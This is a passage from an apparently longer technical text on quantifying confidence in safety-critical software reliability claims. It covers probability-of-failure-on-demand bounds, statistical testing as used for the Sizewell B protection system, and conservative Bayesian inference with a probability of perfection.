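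Even a tiny change to the profile can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it can't do its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The software's operating records may show no failures because the combination never occurred in normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail, even though the new profile otherwise matches the old one. They conclude that the two profiles must be identical for the statistics to carry over.

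IEC 61508 is equally strict about evidence from past use, which must come from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think one could reasonably call this too harsh. They accept that a small change can greatly reduce reliability, but consider this rare. In their view, the old evidence is therefore still relevant, though slightly less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

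Sometimes the direction of the change is enough. If a new plant has fewer of the demands that the software finds difficult and more of the easy ones, the software's pfd should be no higher there than at the old plant, even if nobody knows either value. This holds only if the demands within each class stay the same. If "small leaks" at the new plant are typically slower than at the old one, the software might fail on more of them, so a lower share of small leaks wouldn't guarantee a lower pfd.

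## The bound and the confidence in it

An assessor who is 95% confident that the protection system's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ is using two probabilities. The 10⁻⁴ is a bound on the probability that the system fails on a demand it meets, and the 95% measures how strongly the assessor believes the claim, given the evidence. The pfd has a single value, which is either below 10⁻⁴ or not, and the assessor doesn't know which.

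Uncertainty about which demand will come next is aleatoric, and uncertainty about the pfd itself is epistemic. More testing can reduce the epistemic uncertainty, and so raise the assessor's confidence, without changing the system. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare confidence to trust in a weather forecaster. If forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, people can be 95% confident in the next one because of that record.

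A bound and the confidence in it are hard to interpret separately, because the same assessor can have different levels of confidence in different bounds. Someone might be 80% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵, 95% confident that it is below 10⁻⁴ and 99% confident that it is below 10⁻³. An author can therefore choose between a strong claim with lower confidence and a weaker claim with higher confidence.

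British regulators faced this choice in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, describe what happened. The software-based protection system was supposed to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. However, it was unclear how confident the assessors were in 10⁻³, or how confident the regulators needed to be.

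British nuclear regulation already had a principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". After Sizewell B, members of a government study group suggested a companion principle, that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted it by 2011. Bloomfield and colleagues found in 2007 that the software part of the safety standard IEC 61508 didn't mention confidence, although the hardware part required at least 70% confidence in some failure data.

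### Four kinds of claim

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four kinds of claim by how much probability they contain. For the protection system, they might look like this:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | The software is correct with respect to its specification. |
| Qualitative, about chance | The new system is no less reliable than the old one. |
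| Quantitative bound | The pfd is below 10⁻⁴. |
| Bound with stated confidence | There is 95% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. |

A single case can use all four, but they differ in what would refute them. One wrong output refutes the claim that the software is correct, but one failure doesn't refute the bound, because a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ will still fail occasionally. To refute the comparison, a critic would have to show that the old system is more reliable, which might not require a figure for either system.

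### Internal and external assessment

In an internal assessment, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, probabilities are part of the claims. For example, the argument for the protection system starts with N successful tests and uses a statistical theory to reach a bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Reviewers can challenge the theory and its conditions like any other step in the argument.

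In an external assessment, the claims stay as they are and assessors rate how strongly they believe each one. They might give the claim "the software is correct" a probability of 96%, although the claim itself contains no probability. In Assurance 2.0, assessors assign these ratings only after they have judged the argument logically sound, so a high rating can't make up for an unsound argument. A later section covers how to combine the ratings across a whole case.

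Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby advise making a probability internal if the purpose of the case is to argue for it. The argument then has to justify the number explicitly. A case can also combine the two approaches. For example, it could state the probability that a sensor fails during a mission, while assessors separately rate their confidence in the data behind that figure.

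An external rating can be useful even for a claim that already states its confidence, though Bloomfield and Rushby think it "seems redundant" there. The stated confidence usually depends on assumptions. Suppose a calculation gives 95% confidence in the bound if the test oracle is sound and the test demands follow the operational profile. If an assessor is only 90% sure of those conditions, the calculation supports 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, confidence in the bound. Any higher confidence would need another reason to believe the bound.

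### What a claim and its confidence guarantee

A plant's wider safety case needs the probability that the protection system will fail on the next demand. If the assessor isn't sure of the pfd, this probability is the average of the possible pfds, weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in each. An assessor who is 90% sure that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ and gives 10⁻² a 10% chance should expect failure with probability 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³, about eleven times the value they think most likely.

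Bloomfield and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with 12 safety experts, who judged a safety function in a published case study. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was in the SIL 2 band or better, meaning a pfd below 10⁻². But the average pfd implied by their beliefs was about 10⁻², on the border with SIL 1.

Experts find it hard to give a probability for every possible pfd. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore asked what follows from a single pair. Suppose the expert is willing to say only that the pfd is at most *y*, with doubt *x* and so confidence 1 − *x*. The worst average consistent with this has two parts:

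- With probability 1 − *x*, the claim is true. The pfd is then at most *y*, which contributes at most (1 − *x*)*y* to the average.
- With probability *x*, the claim is false. The pfd could then be anything up to 1, which contributes at most *x*.

Adding the two parts gives

P(failure on a random demand) ≤ (1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

No lower limit is possible without more information, because an expert could believe exactly this worst case: a pfd of *y* if the claim is true, and certain failure if it is false. Some examples show how demanding the result is:

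| Claimed bound on the pfd | Confidence | Guaranteed limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 0.0501 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99% | 0.0101 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 0.0100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.91% | 0.0010 |
| 0 (perfection) | 99.9% | 0.0010 |

To guarantee 10⁻³ from a claim of 10⁻⁴, the doubt can be at most about 10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴ = 0.0009, so the expert needs 99.91% confidence. Strengthening the claim to 10⁻⁵ hardly helps, because the expert would still need 99.90%. Doubt and the claimed bound enter the formula in the same way, so both have to be smaller than the guaranteed figure.

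Guaranteeing a probability of failure of 10⁻⁴ for the protection system would require more than 99.99% confidence in an even stronger claim, and a target of 10⁻⁵ would require more than 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express so much confidence, or be believed if they did.

The guarantee limits only the probability that the expert should give to a failure on one random demand. It doesn't show that the pfd itself is below the limit. Bishop and colleagues warn against using it to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. With 99% confidence in a pfd bound of 10⁻⁵, the guaranteed limit is about 0.01. Treating that as the pfd would suggest a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 demands, but the worst case consistent with the expert's beliefs is only about 1.1%. The 1% doubt is about whether the system is bad, which doesn't change between demands, so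 the doubt doesn't apply afresh to each one.

### From high confidence to certainty

Bishop and colleagues examined an informal argument they had seen people use. An expert who needs a pfd of 10⁻³ collects enough evidence to be 99% confident in 10⁻⁵. Since this is a hundred times better than necessary, the expert concludes that 10⁻³ is certain and uses it in the wider safety case. People seem to have reasoned similarly at one stage of the Sizewell B discussions, when they were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴ and claimed 10⁻³ to be on the safe side.

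The formula gives a limit of about 10⁻² for this expert, ten times higher than the 10⁻³ they wanted. It is a mistake to assume that the remaining 1% of belief lies just above 10⁻⁵, because the expert never said so. The doubt might come from a possible error in the development process that would make the system fail on half of all demands, and a generous margin above 10⁻⁵ would not protect against that.

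Bishop and colleagues found that the result based on prior beliefs alone was too conservative to be useful, but they could support the informal argument if the system then handled some demands without failure. A single success rules out the worst case, a system that fails on every demand, and each further success makes other high pfds less plausible. With 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵, their formula brings the limit below 10⁻³ after four failure-free demands.

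These demands must be representative of real use and must be new evidence that didn't contribute to the original 99%. The oracle must also be perfect. If the expert's doubt is mainly about the oracle, a series of successes recorded by that oracle won't remove it.

Without further beliefs, the guaranteed limit can never fall below the original claim, however many tests the system passes. The worst case assumes that the pfd is exactly *y* whenever the claim is true. An expert can get past this limit by giving some probability to perfection. Bishop and colleagues calculated these limits for an expert who starts with 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0005:

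| Failure-free demands | No stated belief in perfection | 50% belief in perfection | 90% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0028 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 | 0.00040 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

Belief in perfection makes almost no difference before the tests, because the 1% doubt dominates the result. After 1,000 successes, a 90% belief in perfection lets an expert guarantee a figure more than ten times better than the original claim. That 90% needs its own justification, and even a thousand successful tests provide little.

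### What happens if the claim is false

The bound is a special case of a more general formula for risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula and cite an annex to IAEA's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018), a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

P_ok is the probability that the assurance argument is correct. R_ok is the risk if the argument is correct, and R_not-ok is the risk if it is incorrect. Setting P_ok to 1 − *x*, R_ok to *y* and R_not-ok to 1 gives (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, which is the earlier bound. The substitution is slightly pessimistic, because an argument can be wrong even when its conclusion is true.

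Setting R_not-ok to 1 assumes that the system always fails if the claim is false. This is arguably too harsh, because a protection system that misses its target of 10⁻⁴ is far more likely to have a pfd of 10⁻³ than to fail every time, and the engineers would probably have noticed a system that never worked.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accepted that an expert might be sure of being wrong by no more than a factor of 100, but thought that such a limit would be harder to defend. With 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵ and a worst case of 10⁻³, the bound on the probability of failure would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻², about 500 times lower. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the assumed worst case, so a reviewer would want strong evidence for it.

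A later reply accepts the objection and shows that doubt still matters. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace certain failure with a worst plausible pfd. In their example, assessors are 99% confident in a pfd of 10⁻⁹ and sure that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The limit is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This figure is a hundred times lower than the worst case but 10,000 times higher than the claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd). Proving a smaller pfd with the same confidence would barely lower the figure, so the engineers would do better to reduce the doubt about the claim or find evidence for a lower worst case.

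*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a similar example with airliners. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which group it belongs to faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³. These figures are illustrative, but the 737 MAX showed that a certified design can be much more dangerous than its safety assessment suggests.

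Strigini suggests adding backup claims. Even if the main claim of 10⁻⁷ is wrong, the engineers may be able to argue for 10⁻⁴ on other grounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the backup claim holds in 95% of the cases where the main claim is wrong, and that the probability of failure is 10⁻² in the rest. The passenger's risk then falls from 10⁻³ to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The backup would be unnecessary if everyone were certain of the main claim, but regulators like to see such material, and Strigini thinks they are right. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, add that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the limit during early operation.

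The worst plausible pfd is itself a claim that could be wrong, so Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Assuming certain failure is too harsh for a system that has already worked correctly on real demands, but doubt still matters under a milder assumption. With 1% doubt, the chance of failure is sure to stay within about twice the claimed bound only if the worst plausible pfd is no more than 100 times that bound.

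### Whether a stated confidence belongs in a claim

A claim in an assurance case is supposed to be a statement about the system or its environment. "There is 95% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴" doesn't quite fit this definition. If two assessors study the same evidence about the same system, and one ends up 95% confident and the other 80%, the sentence is true of the first assessor but not the second.

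The sentence also doesn't imply that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, because an assessor can reasonably be 95% confident in something that turns out to be false. Nor does a pfd below 10⁻⁴ imply confidence in that bound, since a new system might have a pfd of 10⁻⁶ before anyone has the evidence to be confident.

An author can make the claim less personal by stating where the confidence comes from, as in "the test results and the prior beliefs in the appendix justify 95% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴". Anyone can then check the calculation and get the same answer, but the claim is now about the evidence for the system's reliability. In classical statistics, 95% confidence describes the method, whose bounds would be correct at least 95% of the time over many uses, so it isn't a property of this particular protection system either.

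ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part of the 15026 standard on assurance cases, separates a claim from the confidence in it. Claims are about properties of the system, and the argument establishes them only to a specified level of confidence. Barrett and colleagues likewise treat confidence as a property of the process behind a forecast, separate from the forecast.

Including the confidence level in a claim is still useful because the step from the test results to the claim can then be deductive. If the author leaves it out, that step contains a hidden judgement that 95% confidence is enough.

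The author can make this judgement explicit by using both claims. "The pfd is below 10⁻⁴" goes at the top, because it is about the system, and the claim with 95% confidence goes beneath it. The step between them is inductive, and the author should justify in writing why 95% is enough for this decision. A reviewer could then object that, on this evidence alone, the chance of failure on the next demand might be as high as 5%.

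## Supporting a bound with tests and prior evidence

The simplest evidence for a bound on the pfd is a long run of random tests without a failure. Suppose the protection system's pfd is *p*. It handles each test correctly with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a higher pfd is less likely to pass them all.

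To support the claim that the pfd is below *p*, engineers choose a permitted doubt α, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. They then run enough tests that a system with a pfd of *p* or worse would have at most that chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

For a small *p*, this is roughly 3/*p* tests for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%. The exact figures are:

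| Bound on the pfd | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A bound ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% needs only about 50% more. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a similar table from IEC 61508 for judging existing software by its record. For SIL 4 at 99% confidence, the table gives 460,000 failure-free demands. That figure is for a pfd of 10⁻⁵, the strict end of the SIL 4 band, so software with just enough failure-free demands to show a pfd below 10⁻⁴ would fall far short.

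### Two meanings of 95%

In classical statistics, the 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that a system that has passed meets the bound. If a manufacturer's systems all had a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴, about one in 400 would pass the tests by luck, and the claim would be false for every one that passed.

A Bayesian probability does apply to the particular system, but to calculate it an assessor needs a prior, a statement of how likely each possible pfd was before the tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* successes, the probability that the pfd is below *p* is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹. The engineers need one test fewer than in the classical calculation, 4,602 instead of 4,603 for a bound of 10⁻³ at 99%.

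This agreement depends on the uniform prior, so the distinction can still matter in practice. An assessor with that prior starts with a 50% belief that the system fails on more than half of all demands, and gives a pfd below 10⁻⁴ a one in 10,000 chance. Few people would believe this about software that a competent team had developed and analysed for years. An assessor with good reasons for a more favourable prior could reach 95% with fewer tests.

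### The Sizewell B tests

Sizewell B's computer-based primary protection system attracted public doubts. The Independent quoted Brian Wichmann, the acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, asking whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. A manager at Nuclear Electric, the plant's operator, replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

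Bishop and Povyakalo report that the primary system was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. They describe the tests as part of a confidence-building programme that the regulator required. Littlewood and Wright, who don't name the reactor, appear to describe the same tests, but they write that the operator volunteered them and that licensing relied on qualitative arguments.

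As in the tests by Chu and colleagues, the engineers chose each incident and its details at random, and a simulator turned it into sensor readings. For convenience, they ran the tests for each type of incident, such as pipe breaks, together. They had to finish the whole set even if a test failed, because the first failure in this order might not have been the first in a random order.

If all 5,000 demands end in success, the classical calculation gives these results:

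| Claimed bound | Chance that a system exactly at the bound passes | Confidence in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 95% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 61% | 39% |

The tests are strong evidence for 10⁻³ but weak evidence for 10⁻⁴, because even a system with a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would pass them more than a third of the time. Given the 39%, anyone who wants to claim 10⁻⁴ needs more tests or other evidence, but the figure doesn't mean that the system probably misses that bound.

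The British nuclear industry still uses statistical testing. EDF Energy (2024) lists it as one way to build confidence in a device independently of its manufacturer, alongside a separate assessment of how the manufacturer developed the device. Random tests can also find faults. A University of Bristol case study for REF 2021, a national assessment of British university research, reports an application in which they revealed every fault that standard techniques had found and some that those techniques had missed.

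### When a test fails

A single failure doesn't rule out a bound, but supporting it then takes more tests. For a bound of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, the number of tests required rises from 4,603 with no failures to 6,636 with one. For 10⁻⁴, it rises from 29,956 to about 47,400 at 95% confidence, and from 46,050 to about 66,400 at 99%.

A regulator would not license a reactor protection system with a known fault, whatever the statistics, so the engineers have to repair the fault and test again. One proposal that Littlewood and Wright discuss is to treat the repaired software as new and require the original test again. This ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less cautious than it seems. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. With 100 attempts, it has about a 63% chance of passing the full set at least once, even if none of the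 repairs lowers the pfd.

Littlewood and Wright instead count all the tests and all the failures. With their uniform prior, the test needs 6,635 demands in total if the system fails once and 8,402 if it fails twice. If the first failure comes on the first demand, the repaired system must handle 6,634 more without failing. If it comes on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, the repaired system must handle only 2,033 more.

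Littlewood and Wright still find it odd that a system could fail a test and then face an easier one. This does not happen if the requirement concerns future operation instead of the pfd. Suppose the engineers must show a probability of about 99% that the next 46 demands will all succeed. This also takes 4,602 successes at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the system fails on the last of the 4,602 demands, the repaired system must handle another 4,627, slightly more than the original test required. They prefer this requirement because operators and regulators want to know how the system will perform.

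Neither rule gives credit for removing a fault, which may have contributed very little to the pfd. However, neither accounts for a repair that makes the software worse.

### Four premises and how to challenge them

All these figures assume that the tests follow the operational profile and are independent, that the oracle is sound and that the software doesn't change. The simplified case for the protection system has a subclaim for each of these except independence. A reviewer could therefore attach a defeater to the sideclaim that the list of conditions is complete.

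A pfd can change when the mix of demands changes, as an earlier section showed. To protect a bound against this, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest running at least five tests of every rare class of demand, which for 50 such classes adds at most 250 tests to a campaign of 4,600. This works only if each of those classes makes up no more than about 0.1% of real demands. If engineers know only that no class exceeds 10% of demands, they need 2,996 tests of every class to support a bound of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. For 50 classes, that is about 150,000 tests, five times the usual number.

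Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that can't handle 29 February. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails. This is a good objection to relying on operating records, since a rare condition can easily fail to occur in four consecutive years. Random tests would do better, because 29,956 tests with randomly chosen dates would include 29 February about 20 times, provided that whoever built the profile had thought to vary the date.

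**Independence.** Software can carry information from one run to the next. Another of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run. It would pass all 29,956 tests, and then another 29,956, although it is certain to fail eventually. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that engineers normally reset a protection system after a shutdown, so it starts each demand from the same state and one test does not affect the next. But if the counter advances every time the software reads its sensors, it might overflow after months of continuous operation in the plant and never in a short test. The tests would then have to reproduce those months as well as the incident.

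Suppose the oracle overlooks half of all failures at random. A system with a pfd of *p* then appears to have a pfd of *p*/2, and the engineers need twice as many tests. If the oracle always overlooks one kind of failure, such as a late shutdown signal, no number of tests will reveal it. Bishop and Povyakalo consider the premise of a reliable oracle fairly easy to satisfy for a reactor, because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. Checking for a shutdown is a good way to detect missing signals, but not late ones.

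Daniels and Tudor would discard earlier test results after any change to the software, unless someone can justify keeping them. They also limit the conclusion to the software version and hardware tested. They compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has ten faults repaired. Neither has any known faults at the end, but the second is much more likely to fail later.

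Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models don't give trustworthy results. Their examples show that each premise can fail without anyone noticing, so each needs its own evidence. The examples don't show that the premises fail for every system. A protection system that acts rarely, restarts from a fixed state and has an obvious correct response is one of the best candidates for statistical testing.

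### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing becomes more useful when the assessor already has reasons to trust the software, but a full prior distribution is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right. A software expert sees few products and rarely learns their true pfds.

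Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in the 2011 work that showed how a few successful demands could support an informal argument about margins. It has four steps:

1. Choose the question, such as how likely the system is to handle the next *m* demands without failure.
2. State only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports.
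3. Consider every prior that fits these beliefs, and update each one on the *n* successful tests.
4. Report the worst answer that any of them gives.

Suppose the assessor will state only a probability of perfection, θ, which is the probability that the pfd is exactly zero. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the probability that the software survives *n* demands as the sum of two terms. Perfect software survives any number of demands, so the first term is θ. Imperfect software with a pfd of *q* survives *n* demands with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the second term is (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

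To find the probability of surviving *m* more demands after *n* successes, divide the probability of surviving all *n* + *m* by the probability of surviving the first *n*:

R = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The assessor hasn't stated a value for *q* and might believe in a range of values. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior puts all the remaining belief, 1 − θ, on a single value. If *q* is close to 1, imperfect software would almost certainly have failed the tests, so passing them removes nearly all the doubt. If *q* is close to 0, the software will rarely fail in future either. The worst value is in between, low enough for the software to pass the tests and high enough for it to fail later.

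Take θ = 0.95 and *m* = 10*n*, and write *u* for (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The formula becomes

R = (0.95 + 0.05*u*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*u*)

R has a minimum of about 0.964, at *u* ≈ 0.784. After 5,000 successful tests, for example, the worst *q* is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the assessor can be at least 96% sure that the next 50,000 demands will also succeed. By contrast, Bloomfield and Rushby note that without any other information, *n* hours without failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* failure-free hours. With the uniform prior, the chance of another 10*n* failure-free hours is about 9%.

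The same calculation for other values gives these minimum probabilities of survival when *n* is large:

| Probability of perfection θ | *m* = *n*/10 | *m* = *n* | *m* = 10*n* | Any *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.974 | 0.828 | 0.596 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.99 |

The last column equals θ because perfect software survives any number of demands. With θ = 0.95 and *m* = 10*n*, the tests raise the guarantee only from 0.95 to 0.964, so nearly all of the guarantee comes from the prior belief. Tests contribute much more when there are few future demands compared with the number of tests. If the protection system will face 60 demands in its lifetime and has passed 5,000 tests, even θ = 0.5 guarantees a 99.7% chance that it will handle them all.

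With the same 5,000 tests and θ = 0.5, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, far below the 5% that was possible when the assessor stated only 95% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴.

However, this doesn't mean that the assessor can be confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that the worst prior for one question may be optimistic for another. If the question is whether the pfd is below a bound *b*, the worst prior puts the remaining belief just above *b*, where imperfect software breaks the claim but has the best chance of passing. The guaranteed confidence is then

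θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

For *b* = 10⁻⁴, 5,000 tests and θ = 0.5, this is only 62%. Reaching 95% takes 29,443 tests, almost as many as in the classical calculation. With θ = 0.9, it takes 7,472.

### Justifying a probability of perfection

So far, the probability of perfection has meant an assessor's degree of belief. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) instead interprets it as the chance that a program drawn at random from a population is perfect. The population is all the programs that a development process might produce for a given problem, weighted by how likely it is to produce each one. Evidence about perfection should then come from many programs produced by the same process, rather than from many demands on one program, as it does for a pfd.

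Strigini and Povyakalo outline two arguments for a high probability that software has no faults. The first is that the developers used the same process for similar products that turned out to have no faults. The second is that experience shows their checks catch a known, high percentage of faults. Combining that percentage with an estimate of the initial number of faults gives the probability that none remain. Both arguments are more plausible for simple software.

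Both also have a weakness, because nobody can know for certain that an old product has no faults, even if it has run for years without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo treat such a product as having a pfd very close to zero and adjust the calculation accordingly. It is harder to rule out that the new product differs from the old ones in some important way.

In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) tried to raise a prior belief in perfection using only failure-free tests on the new product, and found the results too conservative to be of much practical interest. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 50% chance that the software is perfect, a 40% chance that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is tiny but not zero, and a 10% chance that its pfd is higher than that. Tests can rule out the last possibility,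 but no realistic number of tests can distinguish perfect software from software that fails once in a trillion demands. In the worst case, the probability of perfection therefore never rises above 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. To get further, the assessor has to rule out some priors as unreasonable before seeing the test results.

Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers about groups of objectives in DO-178C. For example, certifiers could estimate how many of 100 systems that had met all the objectives for low-level requirements would ever fail because of a mistake in those requirements. Researchers could also count how many such systems have been in service without failures of that kind. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both approaches and present them as a way to get a first estimate.

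Critics therefore have good reason to ask where a probability of perfection such as 0.95 comes from, especially for a program as large as Sizewell B's. Such a figure is still attractive because it applies to a system's whole life. To be 99% confident of surviving 100 demands, an operator needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, and for 10,000 demands it needs about 10⁻⁶. A 99% probability of perfection is enough for either. It also still applies if some demands become more or less frequent, as long as the possible demands and the correct responses stay the same.

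### Doubting that tests are independent

The calculations so far are conservative about the prior but still assume that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that assumption too. Besides the pfd, its model has a second unknown, λ, which is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if λ equals the pfd. If λ is 1, the system either fails or passes every test, so a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests.

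Real tests might behave like this if they were all too easy, or if a broken oracle approved everything.

Salako and Zhao considered three assessors who began with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence in a pfd bound of 10⁻⁴. Each saw a 5% chance that test results tend to repeat and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. When the calculation assumed independence, their confidence approached certainty as successful tests accumulated. When it allowed for their doubts about independence in the most conservative way, their confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. Only the possibility that results tend to repeat caused this fall.

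More successful tests can reduce confidence in a bound. For example, a good system with a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and independent failures has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 tests, while the all-or-nothing system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 99.9% chance. A run of 100,000 successes therefore fits the bad system much better than this good one.

A perfect system would fit the run of successes just as well, but the three assessors' priors gave no probability to perfection. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which adding this possibility brings the two calculations much closer together. Their model is also fairly simple and can't represent, for example, failures that cluster at certain times of year. After a very long run of successes, engineers may learn more from rechecking the oracle and the test generator than from running another thousand tests.

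### Worst-case predictions after a failure

Strigini and Povyakalo's formula applies only when every test succeeds. A single failure shows that the software isn't perfect, and an assessor who has stated only a probability of perfection can't rule out a probability of failure on demand close to 1. The guaranteed probability of surviving future demands is then zero, however many tests succeeded.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for any number of failures. The assessor divides the possible pfds into bands and assigns a probability to each. To get a useful guarantee after a failure, the assessor needs enough prior belief in a band of pfds that are very low but not zero. Like the backup claims that Strigini recommends, this belief still supports the argument if the claim of perfection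 turns out to be false.

The top of that band limits how far later successes can raise the guaranteed chance of surviving future demands. If the top is 10⁻⁵, the guaranteed chance of surviving 10,000 future demands can recover to about 90% after a failure. If it is 10⁻³, that chance can never exceed about 0.005%.

Salako and Muhammad also revisited Littlewood and Wright's requirement that the next 46 demands succeed with a probability of about 99%. They replaced the uniform prior with three bands whose probabilities match it, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and used the worst prior that fits:

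| Failures in the tests | Total demands with the uniform prior | Total demands with the worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

When the tests produce no failures, the conservative calculation requires about ten times as many demands as the calculation with the uniform prior. The prior probability of each band is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads that probability within the band. An assessor who can't justify that spread is relying on a mathematical convenience for most of the reduction in testing. Using more bands would narrow the gap, but each band would need its own evidence.

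### Evidence from an earlier system

Engineers often have a long record from an older version of a system, or from the same system in another plant. Salako and colleagues think it is too harsh to discard this evidence. They connect it to the new system with a separate claim that the new system is no worse than the old one.

If the protection system's designers add an independent safety monitor that can also shut the reactor down, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. Its pfd then can't be higher than the old one, whatever that was, though the monitor might interfere with the original system. The argument is weaker if the developers have only repaired known faults, because repairs sometimes introduce new ones. It is weaker still if a better team has built a replacement from scratch, because better methods produce better systems on average, but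 this one might be an exception.

Suppose the old system's record gives 95% confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15% in the worst case, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new system's pfd is also below 10⁻⁴. The 90% has to take account of the old system's record, because a long run of successes makes it more likely that the old system was unusually good, and so harder for its replacement to match. An assessor who settled on 90% before seeing the record may need to lower it.

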